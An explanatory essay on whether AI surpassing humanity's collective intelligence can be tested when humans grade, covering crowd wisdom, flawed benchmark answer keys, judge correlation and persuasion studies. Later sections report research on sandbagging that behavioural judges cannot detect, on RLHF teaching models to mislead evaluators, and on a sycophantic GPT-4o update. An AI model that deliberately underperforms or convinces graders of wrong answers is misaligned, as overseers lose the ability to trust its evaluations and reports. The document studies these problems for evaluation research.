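# Testing for intelligence greater than all of humanity's when the judges are human

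## What "more intelligent than all of humanity" means, and what a test of it needs

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far exceeds human performance across nearly all intellectual tasks. The comparison is often with a single person, but some forecasters make the stronger claim that AI will outthink humanity as a whole. That claim is hard to prove because people, whom the system has supposedly surpassed, judge many of the feats proposed as evidence, such as winning an election or making a hit film.

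Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, made the stronger claim at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He expected AI to be smarter than any single human by the end of that year or the next, and "smarter than all of humanity collectively" by 2030 or 2031 (NDTV, *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End*, 2026). In July he told The Economist that AI may exceed "the sum of human intelligence" in around five years (Nairametrics, *Elon Musk says AI could surpass all human intelligence within five years*, 2026). He had made a similar forecast in April 2024, when he said the "total amount of sort of sentient compute" would probably exceed all humans in five years (Gary Marcus, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, 2026). Marcus, an AI critic, doubts Musk's forecasts and has twice offered him a million-dollar bet, without a reply.

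The wording matters more here than the date. An engineer could estimate total compute by counting chips, but would learn little about what the chips can do. A "sum" of intelligence assumes that people's intelligence can be added together like weights. Only "smarter than all of humanity collectively" suggests a contest that one side could lose, and even then it isn't obvious who would compete for humanity.

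### How high the bar is

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote this definition in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, along with a passage in which Bostrom describes increasing levels of machine intelligence. A machine first roughly matches the human baseline, later matches the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and may eventually reach "strong superintelligence", far above that combined level. Musk's forecast is about when a machine passes humanity combined. Bostrom's definition doesn't specify how many humans the machine has to beat, how well they work together or what tools they have.

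*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report largely from Google DeepMind, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The standard for a collective is the best that a large, well-coordinated group drawn from the whole human population could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best member or through a team of the ideal size. The report gives the example of tens of thousands of coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology and cultural artefacts of 2010. Even 10,000 people would put in 100,000 years of work in that time. The report compares the size of the group to that of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The system must beat such groups reliably, and do the work in perhaps a tenth of the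 time.

The definition fixes humanity's tools at their 2010 level because human ability keeps rising. People with better instruments, textbooks and software can solve problems that defeated earlier generations, so a bar set at "whatever humans can do" would keep rising too, partly because of AI itself. In the extreme case, no system could meet the definition, because humans could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues say the 2010 limit prevents this, since ten years of work from that starting point would not be enough to build a superintelligence.

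They also considered a definition without a date, under which a system counts as superintelligent once it performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of humans. They call this "human obsolescence" and reject it for two reasons. It could be a much higher standard, because humans who use AI may stay useful for a long time. The name is also misleading, because people would still be needed to get results from the system that people find worthwhile.

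Because the date is frozen, nobody can run the comparison. Experts in 2026 have absorbed sixteen years of later results and cannot forget them. The bar is therefore a thought experiment, and any real test has to replace it with a human performance that somebody has recorded or could arrange.

### Three readings of "all of humanity"

The human side could be the best individual, the pooled answers of many people, or the best organised group. Which of these is strongest depends on the task.

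Take a puzzle that one person in 100 can solve. Each person fails with probability 0.99, so 500 people who work independently all fail with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times:

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993

There is a 99.3% chance that the crowd includes at least one solver, and on average it includes five. But the crowd must still pick out a solver's answer. If the 500 draw one answer from a hat, they are right 1% of the time, no better than a lone member. If they vote, about five will choose the right answer, so a wrong answer shared by six can win. The crowd succeeds 99.3% of the time only if its members can recognize the right answer when they see it, as they could with the combination to a lock. A task like this is a checkable task, meaning that a fixed procedure confirms a solution far more easily than anyone can find one. The 99.3% also assumes that members succeed or fail independently.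 Five hundred people with the same training may share the same blind spot, and then adding more of them helps very little.

Old experiments on small groups fit this picture fairly well. AI Impacts' survey *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes a 1932 study in which the psychologist Marjorie Shaw compared individuals with groups of four on logical, spatial and verbal problems. Groups did much better on the problems that anyone solved, mostly because they succeeded more often. Even on the last two problems, which nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and the objection usually came from someone other than the proposer. But in a 1952 study, groups of four did no better than pairs at puzzles in the style of "twenty questions", and in a 1938 study, groups beat individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. Solvers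 can check their answers against the crossing letters, but it is harder to tell whether a new crossword is good.

Pooling is a different mechanism, because nobody has to recognise anything. If people's errors are partly random, averaging their answers cancels errors in opposite directions. In the classic case, visitors to a livestock show in the west of England guessed what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Francis Galton reported in *Vox Populi* (1907) that the middle value of 787 estimates was 1,207 pounds and that the ox weighed 1,198, an error of under 1%.

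Both of those figures are slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and found that the median was 1,208 pounds and the true weight 1,197. The mean of all the guesses, which Galton gave only later in reply to a correspondent, was exactly the true weight.

This story needs some care as a measure of humanity's best, though people often tell it as a triumph of ordinary folk. The mean of the 787 cards has an error of zero and the median an error of 11 pounds, so the crowd's apparent strength depends partly on which one the statistician chooses. There was also only one ox, so nobody can tell how much of the perfect score was luck. And the entrants were hardly a random sample of the public. Galton himself mentioned butchers and farmers, and a reader from Cornwall objected that Galton had understated the point. Perry-Coste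 (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, suspected that the great majority of people who entered such competitions worked with cattle.

In Galton's worksheets, exactly one entrant guessed 1,197 pounds, so the best individual tied with the average. No one could have identified that person before the weighing, but anyone could have computed the average. A crowd guessing a weight therefore doesn't need to know who its best member is, whereas a crowd working on a hard puzzle depends on that person.

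### Can a group have an intelligence of its own?

The organised group is the opponent Genewein and colleagues have in mind, and it is the hardest to measure. The best-known attempt to measure it used a method from intelligence testing. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor, *g*, or general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked whether groups show the same pattern.

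The researchers put 699 people into groups of two to five. In the first study, 40 groups of three worked for up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation over scarce resources, and then played checkers against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. One factor, which the researchers named *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, and the next largest factor accounted for 18%. A group's *c* score correlated at 0.52 with its result at checkers. In a second study, with 152 groups and an architectural design task as the final test, the two factors accounted for 44% and 20%.

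The members' own intelligence seemed to matter surprisingly little. Across both studies, *c* correlated at only 0.15 with the average intelligence of a group's members and at 0.19 with that of its cleverest member. It also correlated with the members' skill at reading emotions in photographs of eyes (0.26), and groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower.

Other researchers have disputed nearly every part of this. *The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Crede and Howardson, 2017) reanalysed six earlier samples and found that the factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. Crede and Howardson suspected that low effort by some participants had inflated even that. *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (Woolley, Kim and Malone, 2018) replied that the critics had misread the evidence and that the data did not support the claim about low effort.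 *Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2016) argued that a group's intelligence comes from its members' IQ. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro) cites Bates and Gupta's estimate that individual IQ explains about 80% of the differences between groups. It also reports a study of 85 students in 29 groups, which found two factors where Woolley's team had found one.

The meta-analyses haven't settled it either. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies with 1,356 groups and reported strong support for a general factor, but Woolley co-wrote it and, as Rowe and colleagues point out, all 22 studies came from the same research programme. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) found a correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on separate test tasks, about half of what the first checkers result had suggested.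 *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) reviews the dispute and cites work in which the single factor appears only for tasks with one correct solution. Riedl and Woolley have since revised their view. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025), they favour a layered model with three factors, based on a data set of the same size as the 2021 one.

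How a group works together probably affects what it can do, at least on some tasks, but it is much less certain that a single number can describe each group. These groups had up to five people and worked for a few hours, and no one has run the experiment with ten thousand people.

Real organisations also fall short of the ideal team in Genewein and colleagues' definition. A commenter on the AI Impacts survey denies that corporations are superintelligences, because outsiders can see their mistakes. A company's share price often jumps when it drops a policy that many traders had known for years to be an error. Some people in the collective had the knowledge, but the organisation didn't use it. A group's collective intelligence, meaning its ability to solve problems, can therefore be higher or lower than its best member's.

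### Task, baseline and judge

Any test of the claim needs a task, a collective baseline and a judge. The baseline is the best result that humanity, or a large organised part of it, has reached or could reach on the task. The judge is whoever or whatever determines whether an attempt succeeded. In the ox competition, the task was to estimate the dressed weight of a live ox, the baseline was the pooled guess of 787 people, and the judge was a weighing scale.

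That test couldn't detect intelligence greater than humanity's because the baseline had an error of zero, so a superintelligence could only have tied with a good crowd. A useful task must make it possible to do better than the best that people can do.

When a test allows scores above the best human's, people may be unable to judge the answers. A system that outthinks every expert will sometimes be right where all of them are wrong, and if those experts are grading, they will mark it down. A system that is merely persuasive could get credit for wrong answers that the experts fail to catch.

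The other difficulty is that nobody may ever have measured humanity's best. The baseline is defined as what people have reached or could reach. What they have reached is on record, but we can only guess what tens of thousands of people could reach if they worked on one problem for ten years. If only three people ever studied a question, and only for a month, a system that beats their result has only been shown to do better than three people did in a month. Beating the record on a question that a whole field has worked on for decades is much stronger evidence, because that record is closer to what people could reach.

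Which of these difficulties applies depends on the kind of judge. Suppose the livestock show had offered three prizes, one of them for the ox that gets the most votes from visitors. The visitors can't be mistaken about which ox won that prize, because winning means getting their votes. Elections and box-office takings work the same way. A victory shows the power to attract votes or ticket sales, and whether that amounts to intelligence is a separate question.

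Another prize goes to the ox that a panel of butchers thinks will yield the most meat. The butchers are estimating a fact and can get it wrong, so the difficulty about human judges fully applies here. The same is true of an expert who grades an essay or a research proposal.

The last prize goes to the ox that weighs the most on the scale. In this kind of test, a procedure checks the result, such as an instrument, the rules of a game or a computer program. People still choose the task and the procedure, but they don't have to be as clever as the contestant to score it. However, no such procedure exists for many of the things people care about, and even a perfect one doesn't show whether humanity's entry was the best it could produce.

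### Whether there is one scale to be ahead on

All of this assumes that "more intelligent" means something when one side is a machine. The psychologist Steven Pinker denies that the usual meaning carries over. *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, his exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, has him defending IQ as a way to compare people with one another but calling it irrelevant to AI. He describes general intelligence as a summary of correlations among human test scores, like a consumer magazine's overall rating for cars. Cars with better engines may also tend to have better suspension, but nobody designs a supercar by extrapolating the rating. If superintelligence just meant sky-high IQ scores, he says, it arrived in the 1970s, when a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than any person. He compares "superintelligence" to "superpower",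 which anyone could define and recognize but which doesn't correspond to any single thing in the world. The same argument would count against extending Woolley's *c* to machines, since *c* also summarizes correlations, in its case among small groups of humans.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They note that there are very many kinds of goals and environments and no principled way to weight them, so equally plausible scoring models can give the same system quite different scores. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, with errors that few humans would make. Testers therefore can't judge a system's broad ability from a silly mistake or from a brilliant result on one kind of task.

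In his reply, Aaronson gives up the single scale but keeps the worry. He says that if people could recognise superintelligence on sight, the concept is coherent enough, and the remaining questions are whether such a thing can exist and when. He sees no reason to think that human brains are near the physical limit, since the width of the birth canal and the supply of energy constrained their growth. He also asks what happens when devices can do everything important that people can do, much better. That question requires a list of tasks, but not an IQ for machines.

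Suppose a system scores 9 and 3 on two tasks where humanity scores 5 and 5. If the tasks have equal weight, the system's average is higher, 6 to 5. If the second task counts three times as much as the first, humanity leads, 5 to 4.5. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rightly object that such a result depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. But if the system scores 9 and 6, it leads under every choice of positive weights. A system that outscores humanity on every task is ahead on any reasonable scale, including the Legg-Hutter measure, the formal scale that inspired Genewein and colleagues.

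The word "virtually" in "virtually all tasks" raises the same problem. Both Bostrom and Genewein and colleagues need it because almost any system will lose at some tasks. Somebody then has to decide whether those tasks are trivial or important, and no measurement settles that. So a claim to have surpassed all of humanity is best read as a long list of separate contests, each with its own task, baseline and judge, plus a judgement, also made by people, about which losses matter.

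## Answers graded and milestones declared by human experts

In most tests of AI systems, experts either write the correct answers in advance or grade the system's output afterward. Both methods work only while the experts know more than the system.

Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, illustrates this with chess. In 1970 the program Mac Hack VI could win some tournaments but was no match for a grandmaster. Grandmasters could have tracked the progress of such programs by grading their moves, and Manheim thinks the grades would have ranked the programs correctly for decades. By the late 1990s the method would have stopped working, because the moves that grandmasters choose aren't always the ones that win. Ten years later all the chess engines were better than the best humans, and a grandmaster would have marked some of the engines' best moves as errors.

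Chess programs could be tested without such grades, because they can play each other and the rules determine who won. Elo ratings turn those results into a measure of strength. Medicine has no such contest. Manheim imagines a system that detects a cancer on a scan where no doctor can see one. Graded against the doctors' labels, this detection counts as a false alarm, and the system scores lower than the doctors. If the patient develops a visible tumour a year later, someone would have to go back and check to discover that the system was right, which Manheim thinks is unlikely. Treatment recommendations are even harder to grade, because doctors won't prescribe a drug they consider wrong for the patient, so there will be no outcome to check.

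### Errors in the answer key

An answer key is the list of answers that a test treats as correct. It has the same weakness as a live grader, because experts wrote it. Suppose 5% of the key is wrong. A system that answers every question correctly then scores 95%, and a system that makes the same mistakes as the key's writers can score more. In general,

score = a(1 − e) + se

where *e* is the share of the key that is wrong, *a* is the share of the correctly keyed questions that the system gets right, and *s* is the share of the key's errors that it reproduces. The perfect system has *a* = 1 and *s* = 0, so it scores 95%. A weaker system with *a* = 0.97 and *s* = 0.8 scores 0.97 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05, or about 96.2%, and finishes ahead.

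The same errors do little harm at lower scores. Two systems that correctly answer 60% and 70% of the questions, and share none of the key's mistakes, score 57% and 66.5%. Both scores are slightly too low, but the ranking is right. A flawed key is misleading mostly at high scores, which are the ones that matter when testing for superhuman ability.

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and the hardest take days. A program scores each answer by comparing it with one that a mathematician supplied. In May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the final error rate for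 the original set at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. In the hardest tier, it corrected or removed 19 of 50.

If all of those errors had put wrong answers in the key, a perfect system would have scored 58% on the original test. The ceiling was probably higher, since a mistake in a problem's wording can leave the expected answer correct. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose after the correction while the rankings stayed broadly similar. This is what one would expect of systems scoring some way below the ceiling.

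The people who wrote and vetted the problems had missed the errors, which were caught by a review that used AI. Experts can often confirm a mistake that they would not have found themselves.

Tests of programming skill have a similar problem, although a computer does the marking. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software projects. The system under test has to change the program's code, and it passes if the new code passes a set of hidden tests. Those tests serve as the answer key, and programmers wrote them to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or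 about 82.

The most common flaw was that tests required details missing from the problem description. In one case, the hidden tests required a function called get_annotation, but that name wasn't in the description, so correct solutions that used any other name failed. In another, the description covered only one of the three bugs the tests checked.

Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the full set, so a system that wrote flawless code but couldn't guess the unstated requirements would have scored around 84%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, so flaws in the test may have accounted for much of the remaining gap to 100%. Three experts had independently screened every problem before the set was released in 2024.

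OpenAI also found systems gaining marks by matching a faulty answer key. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only, which the problem statement didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that the parameter had appeared in a later version of the software, whose release notes were in its training data.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and then had to withdraw the advice. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the test's tasks are broken. Investigator agents with a human reviewer judged 27.4% of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 34.1% broken. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3% must have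 passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those have tests so loose that an incomplete fix passes. On others, the model presumably guessed the hidden requirement or already knew it.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models the economics of paying experts for better answer keys. A question separates the best systems only when its difficulty is close to the limit of what they can do, because they all pass easier questions and all fail much harder ones. As systems improve, only a few top experts can write useful questions, and the paper assumes that the cost of such questions rises faster and faster. That's plausible, but more money can't solve the problem for a test of superhuman ability, because experts can't supply the answer to a question that none of them can answer. Such a question is useful only if something other than an expert's judgment can confirm the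 answer.

### Whether more judges help

A majority vote of several experts can be more accurate than one expert. Suppose fifteen experts are each right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and they err independently. Their majority vote is right about 79% of the time, and with 101 such experts it is right about 98% of the time. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem.

The theorem also implies that when each expert is right less than half the time, adding experts makes the majority less accurate. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of fifteen is right about 21% of the time. Experts do worse than a coin flip on questions where their whole field shares a misconception. These are also the questions on which a system that outthought the field would disagree with it.

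Independence is the other condition, and experts who read the same textbooks rarely meet it. Say that each expert's error has variance σ² and that the errors of any two experts have correlation *r*. The average of *n* experts then has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For *m* fully independent experts it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

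With *r* = 0, fifteen judges count as fifteen. With *r* = 1 they count as one.

In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) measured the correlation among people who run A/B tests for a living. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and records which does better, for example in sales. Visitors' behaviour decides the result, so an expert's prediction can be clearly wrong. Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience looked at screenshots from 50 past tests and picked the winner in each. The original page and the new version had each won half of the tests.

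They were right 48.5% of the time. The picks they felt confident about did no better, at 49.3%, and a majority vote of all fifteen got 24 out of 50. But they agreed with one another to a striking degree, with a correlation of 0.54:

15 / (1 + 14 × 0.54) = 15 / 8.56 ≈ 1.8

So the fifteen experts were equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Recruiting more would hardly have helped, because the formula levels off at 1/r, about 1.9 here, as *n* grows.

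The *r* in the formula is a correlation between errors, but Dooskin measured a correlation between votes. Fifteen experts who were always right would also vote alike, without sharing any errors. Here the experts did no better than chance, so their agreement can't have come from knowing the right answers. Dooskin attributes it to shared folk wisdom about what makes a good web page.

Dooskin, who works for Squoosh, a company that sells AI predictions of A/B tests, labels the result exploratory. With fifty tests, the accuracy figure has a wide margin of error. The level of agreement is the firmer finding, and replacing the human judges with AI judges doesn't get rid of the shared errors. Panels of 16 votes from a language model carried only about as much information as two independent votes, and two different models agreed with each other far more often than either agreed with the real results.

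Pooling works when the judges beat chance and err in different directions, as the visitors who guessed the weight of Galton's ox apparently did. But nobody can tell from the votes alone whether a panel meets those conditions. Dooskin could tell only because each test had a real winner to compare the votes with. When the experts are the only judges, a unanimous vote looks the same whether they are all right or all share a mistake.

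### What a pass and a fail show

Even well-chosen judges can't reward a difference that none of them can see. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) makes this argument mathematically. It represents each judge by a partition of the cases, in which cases that look identical to the judge share a cell. One agent is at least as sharp as another if it can tell apart every pair of cases that the other can. A judge's verdict depends only on what the judge perceives, so the judge has to apply the same standard to every case in a cell.

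A human expert can notice when a system is less discerning than they are, but may not notice when it is more discerning. Suppose a radiologist can tell scans 1 and 2 from scans 3 and 4, but can't tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4. A system that can tell all four apart may still give one answer for the first pair and another for the second, in which case the radiologist would think it only as skilled as they are. A system that can't tell 2 from 3 has to give both the same answer, and the radiologist catches the mistake because they know the two scans need different answers.

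Mahran proves that this holds for every test such a judge can grade. The proof uses an "echo test", in which the judge sends a case and accepts any reply it can't distinguish from that case. A system that passes on every possible case must draw every distinction the judge draws. No other test the judge can grade establishes more about what the system can tell apart. A pass therefore gives a lower bound on the distinctions the system can draw. Harder questions don't raise that bound if the same judge marks them, but a judge that draws finer distinctions can.

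The theorem also implies that adding a judge helps only if the new judge can tell apart two cases that nobody on the panel could tell apart before. A second radiologist with the same training may add nothing, but a pathologist with a tissue sample might be able to tell scan 1 from scan 2.

If the panel included every human expert, a perfect score would show that the system draws all the distinctions that people can collectively draw. It wouldn't show that the system draws any more than that, which the claim about outthinking humanity requires.

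The result covers only the ability to tell things apart, which every skill requires but which isn't itself a skill. A program that copies its input passes the echo test without understanding anything. The model also leaves out memory and treats each distinction as either present or absent. The result limits what a judge can perceive, but people can still judge a system far more capable than they are when they can check its answers, such as the two prime factors of a huge number.

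A fail is weaker evidence than a pass, because a system can fail for reasons other than inability. The answer key may be wrong, as in the coding tests. The tester may have worded the question badly or withheld a tool that the system needed, and another tester may later get the right answer from it. Researchers usually give this reason for treating test results as lower bounds on what a system can do.

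The system may also have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Mahran cites work in which researchers trained models to imitate a weaker model's abilities. If the imitation is exact, no judge who sees only behaviour can detect it. Looking for suspicious failures can also backfire. On an exhaustive echo test, a detector that flags failures would flag only the honestly weak systems, because each of them fails somewhere and a strong system imitating the judge's level never does.

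Imperfect imitations are easier to detect. Mahran points to published experiments in which adding random noise to a model's weights exposed the concealment. An evaluator can also compare the answers with a source that the system doesn't control, such as a system log. But nobody can conclude from behaviour alone that a system lacks an ability unless they assume that it was trying.

### When training teaches a system to convince its graders

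The experts' mistakes discussed so far have had nothing to do with the system they are grading. That changes when developers train a system on people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Training therefore rewards answers that look right to the raters. Looking right is nearly the same as being right while the raters can tell right from wrong, but when they can't, training can reward wrong answers that look right.

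Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, on questions about long passages and on programming problems. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. The models are now old and the evaluators had little time, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to experts who have a week. But the mechanism, rewarding models for answers that evaluators approve, doesn't depend on the particular models. Experts may also be harder to fool when they only have to check one disputed step instead of a whole argument.

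OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with a product in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had started to flatter its users. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened another reward that limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

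### Declaring that a milestone has arrived

Experts also have to decide when a milestone such as superintelligence has been reached. They have to weigh many results against a definition instead of grading one answer, and their decision depends heavily on the definition's wording.

Two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus ask how many months will pass between the first "weak" artificial general intelligence, a system that meets a fixed list of fairly modest tests, and the first superintelligence. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) is about the first superintelligent AI, and the typical forecast in October 2025 was 32.6 months. *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (Metaculus, 2020) is about the first superintelligent "oracle", a system that answers questions rather than acting in the world. The median forecast for the oracle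 was 19.1 months in March 2025 and 22.4 months by October, when the middle half of the forecasts ran from five months to more than thirteen years.

A system counts as superintelligent in the 2021 question only if it can do any task that people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in each field. The examples include professional sport, psychotherapy, original art and science worthy of a Nobel Prize. This standard is very broad, but it compares the system with the best individual in each field, not with humanity as a whole. People would again have to judge several of the examples, since no instrument measures whether a painting or a course of therapy is as good as the best human's. Professionally written forecasting questions often end in dispute or cancellation, even though most concern far simpler events.

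Some surveys avoid defining general intelligence by asking when most members of an expert panel will agree that it exists. Counting votes settles that question easily, but the forecasters are then predicting the panel's opinion. Panelists who read the same papers and see the same demonstrations will tend to change their minds together, for good reasons or bad, so a large majority may reflect very few independent judgements.

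Microsoft invested in OpenAI from 2019 on terms that would change once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the expert panel meant to judge whether it had done so never reached a verdict. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is a much lower bar than superintelligence. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites press reports that a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That replaced expert judgement with a financial test, which measured something other than intelligence.

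OpenAI (2025) announced in October that if it declared AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. These terms gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to object, which is presumably why the companies wanted independent experts to decide. However, the announcement described no role for the panel if OpenAI did not declare AGI.

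The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement doesn't mention a panel. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the independent panel no longer exists and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI.

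Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026) reports that in September 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, OpenAI said its new model GPT-6 Astra had crossed the AGI threshold as the company defines it. Under the previous year's contract, independent experts would have had to check that claim, but by September OpenAI was declaring the milestone itself.

Panels could return as a way to enforce limits on AI capability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI developers to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. Enforcing such a limit would require somebody to certify that a system has not yet reached the next level. By Mahran's argument, no panel can establish this from the system's behaviour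 unless the system cooperates.

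## Winning elections

Fraud and counting errors aside, voters can't be wrong about who won an election, because their votes decide it. But the result may have little to do with the winner's intelligence.

In November 2026, Bruce Giudici won a seat on the Board of Supervisors of Calaveras County, California, with 57.17% of the vote, according to the final unofficial count in *Latest Round Of Numbers For Calaveras Election Ahead Final Certification* (2026). He had died at the end of August after a fall while canvassing. Hindustan Times' *Bruce Giudici, who died after campaigning accident, leads Calaveras County supervisor race* reports that he died too close to the election for officials to take his name off the ballot, and that his campaign continued without him. His voters may have had good reasons, such as preferring anyone the governor might appoint to the living opponent, but his win didn't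 measure what he could do.

### Is the test circular?

In an election, part of humanity would judge whether a system is more intelligent than all of humanity. If people vote for the candidate who seems to have the best judgement, they are acting as graders and have the same weakness as expert graders. A system with better judgement than the voters might propose policies whose benefits they couldn't recognize, and lose to a rival who shared their mistakes. If people vote on something else, such as party loyalty, the result reveals little about anyone's judgement. In both cases, a win shows only that the system satisfied the voters.

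This argument treats voters as examiners, but campaigns also compete with each other to steer them. A system could beat the human campaigns even if no voter recognised its intelligence. In that contest, the ability being tested is steering voters, and the collective baseline is the best campaign that people can run.

The reply largely answers the charge of circularity, but it leaves a much narrower claim. A system could be better than any human campaign at steering voters and still be worse than people at physics or medicine. OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted in a 2023 post that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites this post. If he is right, AI could start winning elections before it is superintelligent, so winning them wouldn't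 prove that it is.

### What the persuasion experiments found

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI already persuades better than skilled people, in four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

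| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching narrowed the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, though the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

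Slowing the AI down did close the gap. It normally sent 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. The AI's advantage seems to come from making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed.

Speed is an advantage, but a group of people can partly match it. Six debaters typing at once could produce over 300 words in a minute and a half. The experiment pitted the AI against one person at a time and disabled copying and pasting, so nobody could use prepared answers. It therefore shows that AI can out-persuade individual experts by text, which is easier than out-persuading an organised team with a library of tested replies.

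The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

These effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

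Two large studies published in December 2025 had already found that AI could change political opinions. In one, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 issues with one of 19 language models. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

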